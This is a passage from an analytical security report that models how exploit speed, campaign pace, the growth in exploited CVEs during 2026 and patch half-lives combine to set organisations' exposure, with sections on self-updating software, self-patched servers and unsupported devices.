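The pace of the campaign also matters more than the speed of the first exploit. For a company with a 3-day half-life, an exploit that arrives after four hours instead of five days raises the share attacked from 3% to 9%. Speeding up the campaign then raises it from 9% to 72%. Agents that write exploits faster affect *T*, while agents that find targets and deal with failed attempts affect *a*, and the PaperCut agents did both kinds of work.

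Several groups can make a campaign fast even if each is slow. Six groups exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within a week of its disclosure. If six such groups each independently reached half of the vulnerable systems every 30 days, together they would reach half every 5 days. If all six started after four hours, a company with a 3-day patching half-life would then see 36% of its systems attacked, compared with 9% from a single group.

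The formula assumes that attackers eventually reach every unpatched system. In real campaigns, attackers leave many of these systems alone, so the formula's results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### More flaws compared with faster exploits

The estimates so far each describe a single exploited flaw, but a company's total exposure also depends on how many flaws attackers use. Forecasts of new flaws for 2026 went out of date quickly. In June, the incident response association FIRST expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By September the projection was about 96,000. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also puts the total above 100,000.

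The number of exploited flaws this implies depends on which ratio one uses.

| Ratio | Share | Exploited flaws per 96,000 CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 2025: remotely exploitable, used in attacks and with working public code | 0.74% | About 710 |
| VulnCheck, 2025: published and exploited in the same year | 1% | About 960 |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026: newly exploited flaws of any age, divided by new CVEs | 1.4% | About 1,340 |
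| VulnCheck, second half of 2023: the same ratio | 2.7% | About 2,590 |

The 1% comes from CyberScoop, which reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. The highest estimate in the table is more than three times the lowest, partly because the definitions differ.

By mid-November the actual count had passed the 1.4% estimate for the whole year. Cornelißen gives 1,363 newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for 2026. VulnCheck had counted 495 by the end of June, so if both figures count the same thing, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 6.4 a day, up from 2.7 a day in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's half-year report found that exploitation was falling behind disclosure, but the newer count suggests that exploitation then began to keep pace.

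VulnCheck's count of 1,363 is 54% more than its total for all of 2025, with seven weeks of the year left. CISA's narrower list has grown more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, 45% more than its 224 for 2025. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that additions to CISA's list rose 37% in a year while published flaws rose 105%. Assuming that exploited flaws double is therefore somewhat harsher than the 2026 data justify, but not absurd.

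In the model, doubling the number of exploited flaws has the same effect on total exposure as attackers arriving one patch half-life sooner:

2 × 2^(−*T*/*m*) = 2^(−(*T* − *m*)/*m*)

Attackers who cut their delay from five days to four hours arrive 4.8 days sooner. By this estimate, that hurts a company more than doubling the number of exploited flaws would if the company's patching half-life is under 4.8 days, and less if it is longer.

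| Patch half-life | Delay cut from 5 days to 4 hours | Twice as many exploited flaws | Twice as many, and half-life doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 1.1 times the exposure | 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 11 days | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 days | 3.1 times | 2 times | 3.6 times |

The last column covers a company whose staff can install only a fixed number of patches a month. If the number of patches it needs doubles, each one waits longer, so the company has both more flaws to fix and a longer half-life. Even for the fastest patcher in the table, this is worse than the arrival of four-hour exploits. Verizon's figures suggest that the typical organization was already close to such a limit in 2025.

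On the refitted curve, too, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the speed of exploitation. The shorter delay raises exposure by about 20%, while doubling the number of exploited flaws doubles it. AI could therefore harm the average organization more by giving attackers more usable flaws than by helping them finish each exploit sooner.

But more CVEs don't necessarily mean proportionally more work or danger. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to the security firm Cisco Talos. Attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws, Hinton reports. One monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws with a single restart, so a tenfold rise in advisories may barely change a company's patch half-life. A similar rise spread over hundreds of separate products would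 be much harder to handle for a company that used many of them.

### Software that updates itself

On 17 July 2026, WordPress released a patch for wp2shell, a combination of two flaws that let anyone run code on an affected website without logging in. Exploitation began within hours, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), and UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* gives the interval in its title. WordPress forced the update onto affected sites. According to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), most sites were probably no longer vulnerable, and heavy attack traffic did not necessarily mean more successful break-ins.

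Nobody has published a half-life for that update, so the six hours used here is an invented value to illustrate the model on such a short timescale. When attacks begin after 90 minutes, 84% of the sites are still exposed, and one day after the patch, 6% are. If a campaign starting at 90 minutes needs 30 days to reach half of the vulnerable sites, it would reach fewer than 1% of them before they update. If it needs a single day, it would reach about 17%.

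Those figures assume that every site eventually updates. If automatic updates miss 5% of the sites, those sites could make up most of the victims of a slow campaign. UT Austin RSOC, which handles security for Texas institutions, describes university department and conference sites whose creators have left and whose servers are not on anyone's inventory. Extra protection may also arrive late, as when Wordfence gave paying customers a firewall rule on the day of the patch but scheduled it for free users 30 days later.

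For self-updating software, the result therefore depends mainly on the share of copies that automatic updates miss, and much less on faster exploits, unless attackers can reach most of the targets within about a day.

### Servers that their owners have to patch

For self-hosted servers and network equipment, the estimate depends most on how long the owner takes to patch the system or block the attack. Attackers first exploited a flaw in the login system of F5's network equipment four days after disclosure, and organizations took a median of 231 days to repair it, according to Qualys. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems were repaired every 231 days, 99% were still exposed at the first attack, so an attacker with an exploit ready four hours after disclosure would have found almost no additional targets.

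In a campaign that reaches half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, attackers would hit 87% of these systems. If owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable systems every seven days, attackers would hit 13%. An owner who can't restart a server for months can get much of the same protection by quickly blocking the attack at a firewall, if the block works.

Exploit speed matters more where attackers have been slow. Attackers first used a flaw in the WebLogic application server 71 days after disclosure, and the median repair took 125 days. On those figures, about 67% of the servers were still exposed when attacks began. If an agent had produced the exploit on the first day, nearly all the servers would have been exposed, about one and a half times as many. AI can therefore hurt slow patchers when it lets attackers immediately use a flaw they would once have ignored for months.

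### Devices that will never get a patch

A device that its manufacturer no longer supports effectively has an infinite patch half-life. All such devices are exposed whether the exploit takes a month or an hour to appear, and each newly exploited flaw gives attackers another lasting way in.

Routers, firewalls and other network edge equipment are the most worrying examples, because attackers can often reach them directly from the internet. Greig reports that 14% of the flaws Google recorded as exploited between January and August 2026 were in edge and security appliances, though many of those products still received patches. CISA issued a separate directive in early 2026 on edge devices that are no longer supported.

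Replacing these devices twice as fast only slightly reduces the share that attackers hit. If owners replace half of them every two years, a campaign that reaches half of the vulnerable devices every 30 days will hit about 96% before they are replaced. If owners replace half every year, it will hit about 92%. But if owners put nine out of ten devices where attackers can't reach them, at most 10% can be hit. The share of devices that attackers can reach matters most in this estimate, and owners can reduce it without waiting for a patch.
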